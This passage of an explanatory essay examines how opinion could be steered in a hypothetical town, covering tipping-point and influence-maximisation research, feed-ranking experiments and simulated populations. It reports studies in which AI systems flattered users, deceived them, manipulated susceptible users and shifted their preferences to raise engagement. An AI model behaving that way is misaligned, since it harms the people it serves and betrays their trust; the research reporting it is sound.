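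Real people don't follow their thresholds so exactly. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) replaced the fixed rule with a probability, so that a simulated person sometimes joins too early, holds back or drops out. At one noise level, people departed from the fixed rule about 3% of the time on average, and these small errors removed most of the unpredictability. By the paper's formula, someone with a threshold of 2 has about a 45% chance of joining a lone rioter in any given round, so a single gap in the thresholds is unlikely to stop the riot for long. Chance behaviour had a stronger effect in larger groups.

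If this is right, a large population is easier to forecast than Granovetter's square, but an operator would have fewer chances to change the outcome with one well-placed intervention, because the outcome depends more on how much people care. But both papers describe simulated crowds, and an operator would still have to estimate real people's thresholds.

### How large a committed minority has to be

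A tipping point is the share of a group that must adopt a behaviour before the rest follow. Earlier estimates for social conventions ranged from 10% to 40%. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested the idea on 194 people recruited online, in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, software paired people at random and showed them a picture of a face, and each person typed a name for it. Players gained 10 cents for typing the same name as their partner and lost 10 cents if they didn't, according to the paper's supplementary materials.

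Each group soon settled on one name. Confederates of the researchers, whom the other players could not identify, then all began typing the same new name and kept to it until the end. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the members, they failed every time, and on average only 6% of the ordinary players were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, where confederates made up between 25% and 31%, most of the ordinary players switched every time. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

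The largest minority that failed was 21%, so the tipping point in the experiment was between 21% and 25%. Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution* quotes Damon Centola as saying that at 24% "you don't see very much effect". No group in the experiment had a minority of that size, and the figure appears to come from the team's mathematical model. In the model, people choose the name they have met most often in their last few encounters, and the tipping point depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

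| Assumption in the model | Minority needed |
|---|---|
| People remember their last 12 encounters (the best match to the players) | About 24% |
| People remember only 4 | More than 10% |
| People remember 100 | About 40% |
| Each person meets only a few others | Slightly less than 24%, but above 20% |
| The new convention is worth twice as much to people as the old one | Less than 10% |

Centola and colleagues acknowledge that 25% is not a universal figure. Their players had no reason to prefer one name to another and earned money by agreeing. A resident of Aldermere gains nothing by voting as her neighbours do, and the ballot is secret. The experiment is probably a better guide to what people are willing to say in public, where they win approval by agreeing with others and are penalised for disagreeing, than to how they vote.

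The size of the minority required is another obstacle. In a town of 20,000 adults, 24% is about 4,800 people who never change their position. An operator who added the minority from outside, for instance with AI personas (accounts run by an AI system posing as a person), would need about 6,300 of them, and residents would have to interact with them as often as with one another. Centola and colleagues anticipated something similar in 2018, citing research which argued that the Chinese government encouraged small groups to join social media discussions anonymously and turn them towards national pride.

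### Choosing whom to start with

In Centola's groups, it made no difference which members were committed, because everyone was equally likely to meet everyone else. It does make a difference in a town, where people meet some residents more often than others. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2003), in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, studied how an operator who can win over only *k* people at the start should choose them to make the expected final number as large as possible. This problem is called influence maximisation. In one of their models, each newly persuaded person gets one chance to persuade each contact, with a fixed probability for each pair, and the process runs until nobody new is persuaded.

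The operator cannot feasibly test every combination, because there are more than 10³⁶ ways to choose 10 people from Aldermere's 20,000 adults. Kempe and colleagues proved that finding the optimal group is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. They proposed a greedy method instead, in which the operator simulates the spread from each possible starting person many times and picks the person with the highest average spread. The operator then repeats the simulations to find who would add most to the first choice, and continues until there are *k* people.

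Suppose Ruth, the pharmacist in Aldermere, would persuade 40 people. The choir leader would persuade 35, but Ruth would also persuade 30 of them. A taxi driver would persuade only 15, none of whom know Ruth. Picking the two people with the largest followings gives Ruth and the choir leader, who together persuade 45 people. The greedy method picks Ruth and then the taxi driver, who adds 15 new people while the choir leader would add only 5, bringing the total to 55.

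The method comes with a guarantee, which rests on diminishing returns: a new person never adds more to a larger starting group than to a smaller one within it. It follows that each choice closes at least 1/*k* of the gap between the spread so far and the best possible spread. After *k* choices, the remaining gap is at most

(1 − 1/*k*)*ᵏ* < 1/*e* ≈ 37%

of the best possible spread, so the method achieves at least about 63% of it. (The guarantee is very slightly weaker in practice, because simulations only estimate the spread.) Khanna and Lucier (2014), in *Influence Maximization in Undirected Networks*, showed that the greedy method does a little better than 63% when ties work equally in both directions. For one-way ties, guaranteeing more than that is itself NP-hard.

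Kempe and colleagues tried the method on a network of 10,748 physicists who had written papers together. In one model, it reached about 18% more people than choosing the physicists with the most co-authors, many of whom were clustered together. In another model, where each joint paper gave a 10% chance of passing the idea on, the first well-chosen person reached almost a quarter of the network. Adding more well-connected people then helped very little, and with more than 12 starting people, choosing them at random worked better than choosing the best connected.

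All of this assumes that the operator knows who is connected to whom and how likely each person is to persuade each contact. Kempe and colleagues used simple made-up values for these probabilities and did not try to estimate the real ones. An outside campaign would find it very hard to collect them. Even a platform, which knows many of the connections, would need experiments to separate influence from friends' tendency to be alike.

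The guarantee also fails without diminishing returns. In the crowd with no thresholds of 1 or 2, the first bystander the operator recruits adds one rioter and the second adds 98. Kempe and colleagues avoided this problem by treating thresholds as random and averaging over the possibilities. They proved that when every threshold is fixed, no efficient method can guarantee any useful fraction of the best spread, assuming the computer science conjecture that P and NP differ is true.

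Researchers can also use this mathematics to judge a campaign after it has happened. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) examines 4,116 chains of reposts on Twitter from the 2019 British general election. It compares the number of ordinary users who reposted directly from apparently coordinated accounts with the most that the same number of accounts could have reached from the best positions in the chain. In the larger chains, the accounts often reached only about 10% of that maximum.

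State-backed campaigns that Twitter had identified looked stronger. When researchers simulated how messages would spread through the campaigns' repost networks, the accounts in most of the Iranian campaigns spread them more effectively than an equal number of accounts chosen for their central position. Accounts in the Russian and Chinese campaigns generally did worse than the centrally placed accounts. But the researchers assumed a 30% chance that a message would pass along each link, and a repost doesn't show that anybody changed their mind.

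### Villages in Honduras

Field trials by the sociologist Nicholas Christakis and his colleagues suggest that an operator may not need a full map of who knows whom. A campaign can pick villagers at random, ask each to name a friend, and start with those friends. The friends will tend to be better connected than the people who named them, because someone with many friends is more likely to be named.

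David Kim, Christakis and colleagues tested whether the choice of first recipients affects how widely a health product spreads in a village (*Social network targeting to maximise population behaviour change*, 2015). In 32 Honduran villages, they gave a few people multivitamins, or chlorine for purifying water, along with tickets that others could exchange for the same product. Villagers redeemed about 74% of the vitamin tickets when the first recipients were friends named by randomly chosen villagers, 66% when the recipients were themselves chosen at random, and 61% when they were the people named most often.

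Edoardo Airoldi and Christakis (2024) followed this with a 22-month health education programme in 176 villages. Starting with named friends again let the programme reach a given level of uptake by visiting fewer households. Knowledge spread more easily than behaviour. These effects occurred in real communities, but the advice was open and useful, and no opponents were arguing against it.

Duncan Watts and Peter Dodds questioned the importance of popular people in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation* (2007). They simulated the spread of opinions under many different assumptions. Under most of them, large cascades depended much more on a critical mass of easily influenced people than on an exceptionally influential person at the start. Watts and Dodds did not rule out that influential people sometimes matter, and their results came from simulations. But if they are right,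 buying the support of a few celebrities would be a poor strategy for an operator. Follower counts don't show what the operator would need to know, which is how easily ordinary people change their minds and whether those who do so easily are in contact with one another.

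## Feeds ranked by user reactions

A social media company can directly observe who changes their mind easily and who talks to whom. It also decides what those people see, which makes it the obvious candidate for a manipulator.

### How a feed puts posts in order

Feed ranking is the algorithm that decides which posts a user sees and in what order. When Ruth, the pharmacist in Aldermere, opens her app, the software first gathers candidates, which are recent posts from accounts she follows and posts from strangers that people like her have enjoyed. A model trained on past behaviour then predicts the chance that she will react to each post in various ways, such as liking it, replying or sharing. The software multiplies each chance *p* by a weight *w* that the company has chosen for that reaction, and adds up the results:

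*score* = Σ *wₖ* × *pₖ*

The software puts the highest-scoring posts at the top, usually after some adjustments so that one account doesn't fill the screen. As with advertisements, it learns from how Ruth responds.

Suppose Ruth has a 12% chance of liking a photo of a flooded street, a 1% chance of replying to it and a 1% chance of sharing it. For a rant about the waterworks, the chances are 4%, 5% and 1%. If a like or a reply counts for 1 and a share for 2, the photo scores 0.15 and the rant 0.11, so the photo ranks higher. If the company raises the weight of a reply to 10, the rant ranks higher, with 0.56 to the photo's 0.24, although nothing about Ruth has changed. The company could fill the town's feeds with arguments about the waterworks this way without having an opinion on the subject. If it favoured the sale, it could also add a small bonus to the score of every post supporting it,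 and Ruth would have no way of telling.

The effects of a ranking change are hard to judge from a company's announcements. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) examined three changes to Facebook's ranking, including one in 2021 that explicitly reduced the visibility of political and civic news. The estimated effect on the volume of political posts was below 1% over every period studied.

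Companies can measure how ranking changes a feed much better than outsiders can. Twitter, now X, kept a randomly chosen group of accounts, nearly 2 million of them active daily, on a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used this group to show that ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a later audit, found that the ranked timeline contained less news than the chronological one, and that this news may have been more moderate. Both studies measured what people saw, but not whether it affected them.

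### Experiments on real feeds

In January 2012 Facebook altered the feeds of about 689,000 users for a week without telling them. It hid some of their friends' posts, choosing posts with positive words for one group and posts with negative words for another. Adam Kramer and two co-authors published the results in 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. An effect that small could be detected only in an enormous sample, and word counts are a crude measure of mood. The secrecy caused more controversy than the effect. In *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, Ferrara and Yang (2015) objected that such experiments manipulate content on a massive scale with unknown consequences for the people involved.

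Meta worked with outside academics to study consenting users around the 2020 US election. Andrew Guess and his colleagues studied more than 20,000 users on each of Facebook and Instagram, and gave a randomly chosen group a chronological feed for three months. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that this group spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook, but their political attitudes and level of polarisation did not detectably change. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* describes two related experiments with the same outcome. One showed users fewer reshared posts, and the other, reported by Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), showed them fewer posts from like-minded sources.

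*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on X feeds that needed no help from the platform. The figures here come from the preprint; *Science* published a later version in 2025. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that intercepted their X feed and reordered it within about three seconds. A large language model scored each political post against eight criteria, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence, and flagged posts that met at least four. After three days without changes, the extension for a week either moved flagged posts far down the feed or added more that matched the user's politics.

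Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. Those who saw more ended 2.48 degrees colder than theirs, with an interval from −4.79 to −0.17. Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be tiny. The researchers equate the estimates with about three years of change in American partisan feeling. The two effects were similar in size even though the extension pushed down about 85 posts per person a day in one experiment and added only about 11 in the other.

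About 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, and the researchers detected no change in how much people used it. They consider this good news because a company might be able to reduce hostility at little cost. The same result also means someone could increase hostility without the change showing up in the usual business statistics.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own ranking in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, again without the company's cooperation. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one became more conservative on several current issues. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump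 unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Volodymyr Zelensky, the Ukrainian president, positively. On an index of all the policy and news questions, they moved 0.12 standard deviations to the right. Party allegiance and feelings towards the parties did not change. The effects seem to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved.

Among people who started on the ranked feed, switching the ranking off changed the same two answers by 1 point or less. This group was three times as large as the other, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the smaller change.

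### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What changed | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2012 | Fewer positive or negative posts | 1 week | Very small change in word choice |
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Ranking switched off | 3 months | No detectable change in attitudes |
| X, 2024 | More or fewer hostile political posts | 1 week | About 2 degrees in feelings towards the other party |
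| X, 2023 | Ranking switched on or off | 7 weeks | Shift on current issues when switched on only |

The results probably differ more because of what the researchers changed than because of how long each experiment ran. Duration can't be the main explanation, because one week on X had an effect that three months on Facebook did not. Switching to a chronological feed alters many things at once, and in the 2020 study some of the changes may have offset each other, since users saw more untrustworthy content but less incivility. Piccardi's team moved only posts they expected to polarise users. They also recruited people whose feeds were at least 5% political. They surveyed participants the day after the experiment, so the effect may not have lasted.

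Another reason, Gauthier and colleagues suggest, is that a ranked feed changes whom people follow. Participants who switched to the ranked feed on X began following conservative activists, and people who leave a ranked feed keep following the accounts they found there. An experiment that only switches ranking off would then find no effect, even if ranking had already had one. This explanation fits the Facebook result but isn't proven. Chronological users had chosen that setting over the default, and they may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Many of them had presumably used the ranked feed before the seven weeks studied in 2023.

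The results also depend on which outcome a study measures. Opinions about a current investigation are easier to change than loyalty to a party, and the 2023 study found that only the opinions changed. Feelings towards the other party did change in the 2024 experiment, where researchers had selected the posts for hostility.

All four experiments changed some users' feeds while almost everyone around them kept their usual ones. If a company changed every feed in Aldermere at once, each resident would also see posts from neighbours whom the new feed had affected. This kind of spillover, which was measured in Facebook's voting experiment, could make the total effect larger than any of these estimates.

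### How a feed could manipulate without anyone intending it

Nobody in these studies set up the ranking software to change opinions, but it might still learn to do so if changing people made them easier to engage. Tom, the retired engineer in Aldermere, clicks on 50% of gardening posts and 40% of angry posts about the council. After a day of angry posts, he is angrier and clicks on 80% of them. If he sees ten posts a day, two days of gardening produce 5 + 5 = 10 clicks, and two days of anger produce 4 + 8 = 12. Software that maximises today's clicks therefore starts with gardening, while software that maximises the two-day total starts with anger. To do this, it needs only data showing that this order of posts gets more clicks, without any representation of anger.

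Write *u* for what Tom wants, *x* for what the feed shows him and *r* for the engagement that results. Over two days the software maximises

*r*(*u*₁, *x*₁) + *r*(*u*₂, *x*₂), where *u*₂ depends on *x*₁

Because *x*₁ affects *u*₂, the software can gain by changing what Tom wants as well as by giving him what he wants. If *x*₁ had no effect on *u*₂, the best policy would be to give him what he wants each day.

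Rewarding only today's clicks, the simple remedy, can fail, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They built a game in which software repeatedly chooses between two actions, called "take" and "invest" here ("defect" and "cooperate" in the paper). The reward depends on the current action and the previous one.

| | Take now | Invest now |
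|---|---|---|
| After taking | −0.5 | −1 |
| After investing | 0.5 | 0 |

Taking always earns half a point more now but reduces the next step's reward by a full point. Starting from the top row, taking twice earns −1 in total, while investing and then taking earns −0.5. Software that maximises only its present reward should always take, and the standard learning algorithms did so. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst performers with altered versions of the best. With this loop, the software often learned to invest, although each copy was still maximising only its present reward. Copies that happened to invest had better scores when the outer loop compared them, so the loop kept them.

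A company that tries out several versions of its feed for a few weeks and keeps the one people use most is running a similar outer loop by hand. Krueger and his co-authors built a toy news recommender, though they didn't test this manual version of the loop. With the outer loop, the recommender predicted clicks more accurately and changed the simulated readers' interests more. It also changed the mix of readers, because those who disliked the recommendations used the service less. Engagement can therefore rise because hard-to-please readers have left, even if nobody has changed their mind.

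*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared short-sighted and long-sighted recommenders on simulated users. The long-sighted one got 7.49 units of engagement, 31% more than the short-sighted one's 5.71. The researchers also scored the same recommendations by the tastes users had at the start. The short-sighted system then scored 1.99 and the long-sighted one −0.08, which means the long-sighted system's recommendations had essentially no value by users' original tastes. The short-sighted system also shifted tastes, but less.

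The researchers then penalised the long-sighted system for moving users away from their original tastes, or from the tastes they would have developed if they had seen random recommendations. This raised the score based on original tastes to 6.21 but cut engagement to 5.28. The researchers call this drop slight, but a company that sells advertising would not consider a 30% loss of engagement slight. They designed the environment so that changing users would increase engagement, so the results don't show how much it would do so on a real platform.

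### Chatbots trained on approval

Developers can also train chatbots on user reactions, and a chatbot can tailor every sentence to the person it is talking to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users described a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs, to a chatbot therapist. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It identified them from cues in their background, such as signs of gullibility, though the result also held without such an explicit hint.

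Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. Filtering the training data with a second model helped in some settings but backfired in another, where a booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk customers out of the trip instead. All the users were simulated, with weaknesses written in by the researchers.

Evidence from real users came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this behavior partly to a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers had felt that something seemed off, but the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI released it, then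 began withdrawing it three days later.

Meta deliberately ran a related experiment, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It trained a chatbot partly to earn heart reactions and tested it on live users, with at least a million prompts per version. The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them. Users give hearts to about 0.1% of messages, so this is roughly three extra hearts per 10,000 messages. The chatbot became more "bubbly", and over-training on hearts led it to end conversations with repetitive declarations of love. The paper's offline scores for helpfulness and safety fell, although both held up according to its introduction.

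Both cases confirm that training on approval can distort a chatbot's behaviour towards real people. Neither shows a chatbot singling out susceptible users, which was the more worrying part of the 2024 result, and neither company reports having looked for this. User ratings would be a poor way to detect it. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advisers had a hidden objective. The odds that people chose the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful.

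OpenAI's first statement on the GPT-4o update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That is a sensible way to reduce flattery that people soon tire of. But in Tom's example, a longer horizon is also what makes changing the user worthwhile, so the fix could replace one problem with another. Williams and colleagues tried training over longer conversations and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour, which they attributed to unstable training.

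### Whether deployed feeds do this

In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence on preferences occurs in practice. The 2023 experiment on X provides a partial measurement. After seven weeks, the researchers compared participants' chronological feeds, whose contents depend only on the accounts they follow. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked feed had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who didn't switch. The ranking had changed which accounts people followed, and that change didn't depend on the ranking staying on. Users of the ranked feed also engaged more.

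It is unclear whether the software promoted activists because people who follow them use X more later on. It may simply have favored posts that get many likes, since posts averaged 13,212 likes in the ranked feed and 2,781 in the chronological one. In that case, users' new habits could be a by-product of seeing popular posts, and the company could correct this by adjusting a few weights. If the software was instead optimized to increase later use, it would tend to find another way to change users' habits after such an adjustment.

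Ranking may not always increase engagement. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a switch to chronological feeds and found that it reduced retweets by 1.5 per user on average, but increased engagement in about a third of the months studied. The simulated users could see only accounts they already retweeted, so the model leaves out the new follows that seem to have mattered on X.

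A platform could test how its ranking goal affects users by randomly splitting them into two groups. It would rank one group's feeds to maximize immediate reactions and the other's to maximize use over the following months, then compare how much each group's interests and opinions changed. Outside researchers can't run this test without access to the ranking system and its data.

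## Simulated populations

Aldermere is far too small for an experiment that could detect a half-point change in votes, and the water company would rather not test bad ideas on the people it hopes to win over. A simulated population, a set of AI agents that each stand for one person, would let it rehearse the campaign and drop most of those ideas before any resident saw them.

How much the rehearsal helps depends on what the company wants to forecast. A town's average opinion is the easiest to predict, because mistakes about individuals partly cancel out. Predicting Ruth's response to a post is harder. Predicting a cascade is harder still, because Ruth's response changes what her neighbours see, and their responses change what everyone else sees.

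### Building a copy of one person

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built AI agents to simulate 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer talked with each person for about two hours, following a script that sociologists had written for another project and adding its own follow-up questions. It asked about their life story and their views on subjects such as race and policing. The average transcript contains about 6,500 words spoken by the person interviewed.

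The method involves no training. To find out how the agent would answer a survey question, the researchers put the whole transcript into a large language model's prompt, tell the model to imitate the person, and add the question. They can also build an agent from a survey record by putting the person's answers to other questions in the prompt instead.

A 2026 revision of the study, which used Claude Opus 5.5 instead of the older GPT-4o, examined where the model's answers come from. The answer appears directly in the interviews for about one question in ten, and the interviews give some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. For the remaining half, the model presumably relies on what similar people tend to say.

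Participants received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, so copying every adult in Aldermere this way would cost $1.2 million, if they all agreed to be interviewed. A shorter interview might be enough, since the share of correct answers fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript.

### What 85% accuracy means

The agents in the 2024 version matched 68.85% of people's answers to 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. Asked again two weeks later, the same people matched 81.25% of their own earlier answers. The 85% accuracy for which this version became known is the first figure divided by the second. The adjustment is fair, since an agent shouldn't be expected to predict an answer that the person changes within two weeks. But it doesn't show how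 many answers one could get right without knowing anything about the person. The revision reports the raw figures needed to work that out.

| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched | Relative to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% |
| Age, sex, race and politics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey record | 72.8% | 92% |
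| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Giving everybody the most common answer scores 75% on the scale used for the headline figure. Adding the interview closes half of the remaining gap, and adding both the interview and the survey record closes two-thirds. Demographic details add only about one point. The newer model seems to have added little. With interviews alone, it matched 69.4% of answers, compared with 68.85% for GPT-4o, although the later test was probably harder because the researchers had removed 27 questions that overlapped with the interview. These agents may be limited by how much information they have about the person rather than by the model's capability.

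The agents did much worse at predicting what people do with money. Participants played five short games in which they could share, trust or cooperate for real payments. No agent predicted their choices better than guessing the average choice for everyone, and adding interviews didn't help. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal how people see themselves but not how they act when something is at stake. This is a serious limitation for an operator who wants votes rather than survey answers. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) adds that the study compares only recorded answers and doesn't test whether an agent could pass for the person in conversation or keep up as the person changes.

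(Three of the study's authors, Park among them, have since co-founded Simile, which develops simulations of human behaviour. They designed the study and first analysed it before founding the company.)

### Average opinion and the effect of a message

Even average opinion is hard to simulate accurately. The best agents in the revised study missed the average answer to a question by about 0.16 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question that splits the population evenly, that would be an error of 8 percentage points, whereas an ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points. To measure average opinion, the water company would do better to commission a poll, but it mainly wants to know which of two leaflets gains more support. An error that affects both forecasts equally cancels out in that comparison.

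Simulations have predicted the results of survey experiments surprisingly well. *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) covers 70 American survey experiments with 469 measured effects and about 119,000 participants. The researchers had GPT-4 answer as a range of Americans would after reading each version of the material, and took the difference between the average answers as the predicted effect. The predictions were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges. In an earlier version of the work, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85. It stayed high for experiments that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the accuracy can't simply come from memorized results.

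However, the predicted effects were consistently too large. A correlation of 0.85 means that the model is good at telling strong effects from weak ones, but the correlation would be just as high if every prediction were five times the true figure. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, which also had its agents take part in five experiments, the effects predicted by the best agents had a correlation of 0.92 with the real ones but were typically 4.9 times as large. The number of people an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a company that planned a real test around such a forecast would recruit only about 1/24 of the people it needed.

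In one of the five experiments, the real effect was close to zero. Simulations using agents built from demographic details produced a significant positive effect, while those using agents built from survey records produced a significant negative one. Political messages usually have small effects, so the water company would often be simulating effects small enough that even the predicted direction could be wrong.

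Choosing between similar leaflets is also harder than the 70 experiments suggest, since they covered many different subjects. In a second set of 15 megastudies, each testing many treatments at once, Ashokkumar and colleagues found correlations that were lower but still comparable to those of pooled experts.

Simulated populations may also help a campaign find its best general advertisement more than they help it decide who should see which one. *The AI interviewer* reports that Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments and reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. An interaction means that the effect of one thing depends on another, as when an advertisement works better on tenants than on homeowners, and targeting relies on such differences. The 47% is only suggestive, because many interactions in psychology involve two features of the experiment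 rather than a type of person.

### Centaur

Another approach is to train a model on what people have done. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues described the best-known example, Centaur, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They converted data from 160 psychology experiments into text, covering more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. They then trained Meta's Llama 3.1 model to predict each choice from the instructions and the participant's earlier choices. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of the training data better than specialised psychological models did. It could still predict choices when the researchers changed the story around a task.

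Critics doubted that Centaur worked like a human mind. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test where people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to choose option A, but Centaur often still chose what the original participants had chosen.

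An operator who only wants forecasts could ignore the memory test. The result with the altered instructions is a more serious problem, because a model that responds little to changes in what people have been told can't forecast how they would react to a different message. Centaur's training data also consists largely of laboratory tasks such as choosing between gambles, which are very different from a campaign about a waterworks.

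### Copies that resemble each other

In *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors* (2026), Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues compared people with agents built from their detailed survey records. Across 19 studies, the average correlation between the agents' answers and the people's own was only about 0.2. One reason for such results is that a model given a description of a person may still answer mostly as it would for anyone. Park and colleagues checked this by comparing agents' answers with those of the person and those of an agent told nothing about the person. Agents given only demographic details agreed with the uninformed agent 75% of the time and with the person 61% of the time. When the interview and survey record were added, they agreed with the uninformed agent 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time.

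Predicting reactions to posts, which a social media campaign would need to do, has also proved difficult. Bojić, Felfernig and colleagues (2026), in *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*, showed 56 posts to 1,511 people in Serbia and asked 27 language models to predict each person's reactions from a description based on their survey answers. On a scale where 0 means no better than ignoring the input and 1 is perfect, the agents scored 0.29 at predicting likes and dislikes. A conventional text classifier, which learns from the words that appear, scored 0.36. The researchers conclude that the agents mostly picked up what kind of post people like, rather than simulating the individual, and that they are not yet accurate enough for precise individual targeting. Unlike the classifier, the agents needed no past reactions to learn from, so a campaign could use them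 on its first day.

Simulated people also vary too little. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, answers from agents with demographic details had 70% of the spread of real answers, and answers from agents given the interview and survey record had 87%. The agents' attitudes also matched their ideology too closely. The average correlation between the two was 0.26 among the real participants, 0.38 among the best agents and 0.57 among those with demographic details. Pew Research Center, which has experimented with AI stand-ins but doesn't publish their answers as polls, also reports that they stereotype groups and understate disagreement.

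Leaving eccentrics out of a simulation may hardly affect a forecast of average opinion. But they can determine the outcome in a crowd like Granovetter's rioters, and a simulated Aldermere with only 87% of the town's real variety might contain nobody willing to go first.

### Linking the agents

To simulate a crowd, researchers place each agent in a network and update all of them in steps. At each step, an agent's new state *s* depends on its current state, on what reaches it from its contacts, on how it tends to behave, and on its surroundings:

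*sᵢ*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*sᵢ*(*t*), messages from contacts, behaviour, surroundings)

*Large Population Models* (Chopra, 2025) describes software that does this for 8.4 million simulated New Yorkers, drawn from census data and linked through households, workplaces and travel. Asking a language model what each of them would do every day would take far too long, so the software groups people who tend to decide alike into archetypes. With 50 archetypes, a simulation of Aldermere over the ten weeks before the vote would need 3,500 decisions from the language model, one per archetype per day, rather than 1.4 million. By Chopra's figures, the New York simulation runs in 5 minutes, compared with 50 hours for a conventional one.

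Chopra's main case is COVID-19, where one question is whether a stimulus payment would change how people behave and so how the disease spreads. Health authorities can tune such a model against clinical reports and mobility data, but he notes that several different settings may still fit the data equally well. An operator simulating the spread of an opinion has no data as reliable as test results to tune a model against. Archetypes also remove much of the variety that cascades can depend on, since everyone in a group decides the same way.

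Errors can also build up over time. *Coupling Macro Dynamics and Micro States for Long-Horizon Social Simulation* (Zhang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) shows why simulations tend to get stuck on the majority view when agents react to a running summary of public opinion. Suppose agents lean towards the current majority by an average of 1 percentage point per step, and the summary is wrong by at most 0.2 points. Once outside news stops, the majority grows by an average of at least 0.8 points per step, so 55% becomes 63% or more after ten steps, whatever real people would have done. The researchers gave each agent an opinion that changes gradually, which cut the mismatch with the course of real events by 75% over long simulations and by 67% for events in which opinion reversed. A noticeable mismatch remained, and the simulation began with a warm-up on real data from the event.

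Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, removed nearly all of these difficulties by forecasting a crowd that really did consist of AI agents. They put 1,000 copies of a small language model in a network, gave some of them a political post to share, and told each of the others how many of its contacts had shared it. To predict the outcome, they first measured a single agent. For each number of contacts *k* and number of sharers *m*, they asked it 200 times whether it would share the post, which gave a probability *f*(*m*, *k*). An agent decides again whenever another contact shares, so the chance that it has shared by the time *m* contacts have done so is

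1 − (1 − *f*(1, *k*)) × (1 − *f*(2, *k*)) × … × (1 − *f*(*m*, *k*))

If each chance is 10%, for instance, five sharing contacts bring the total to 41%.

Calculations based on these measurements closely matched the full simulations, including how many initial sharers a post needed to spread widely. But the measurements had to be very detailed. An agent almost never shared a post when 2 of its 10 contacts had, but when 20 of its 100 contacts had, it shared with a probability of 20% to 94%, depending on the post. When Baumann and Starnini used an average response that ignored the number of contacts, their forecasts of the final proportion of sharers in networks with a few very well-connected accounts were off by 17 to 38 percentage points on average. Measuring every case took about two million queries per post.

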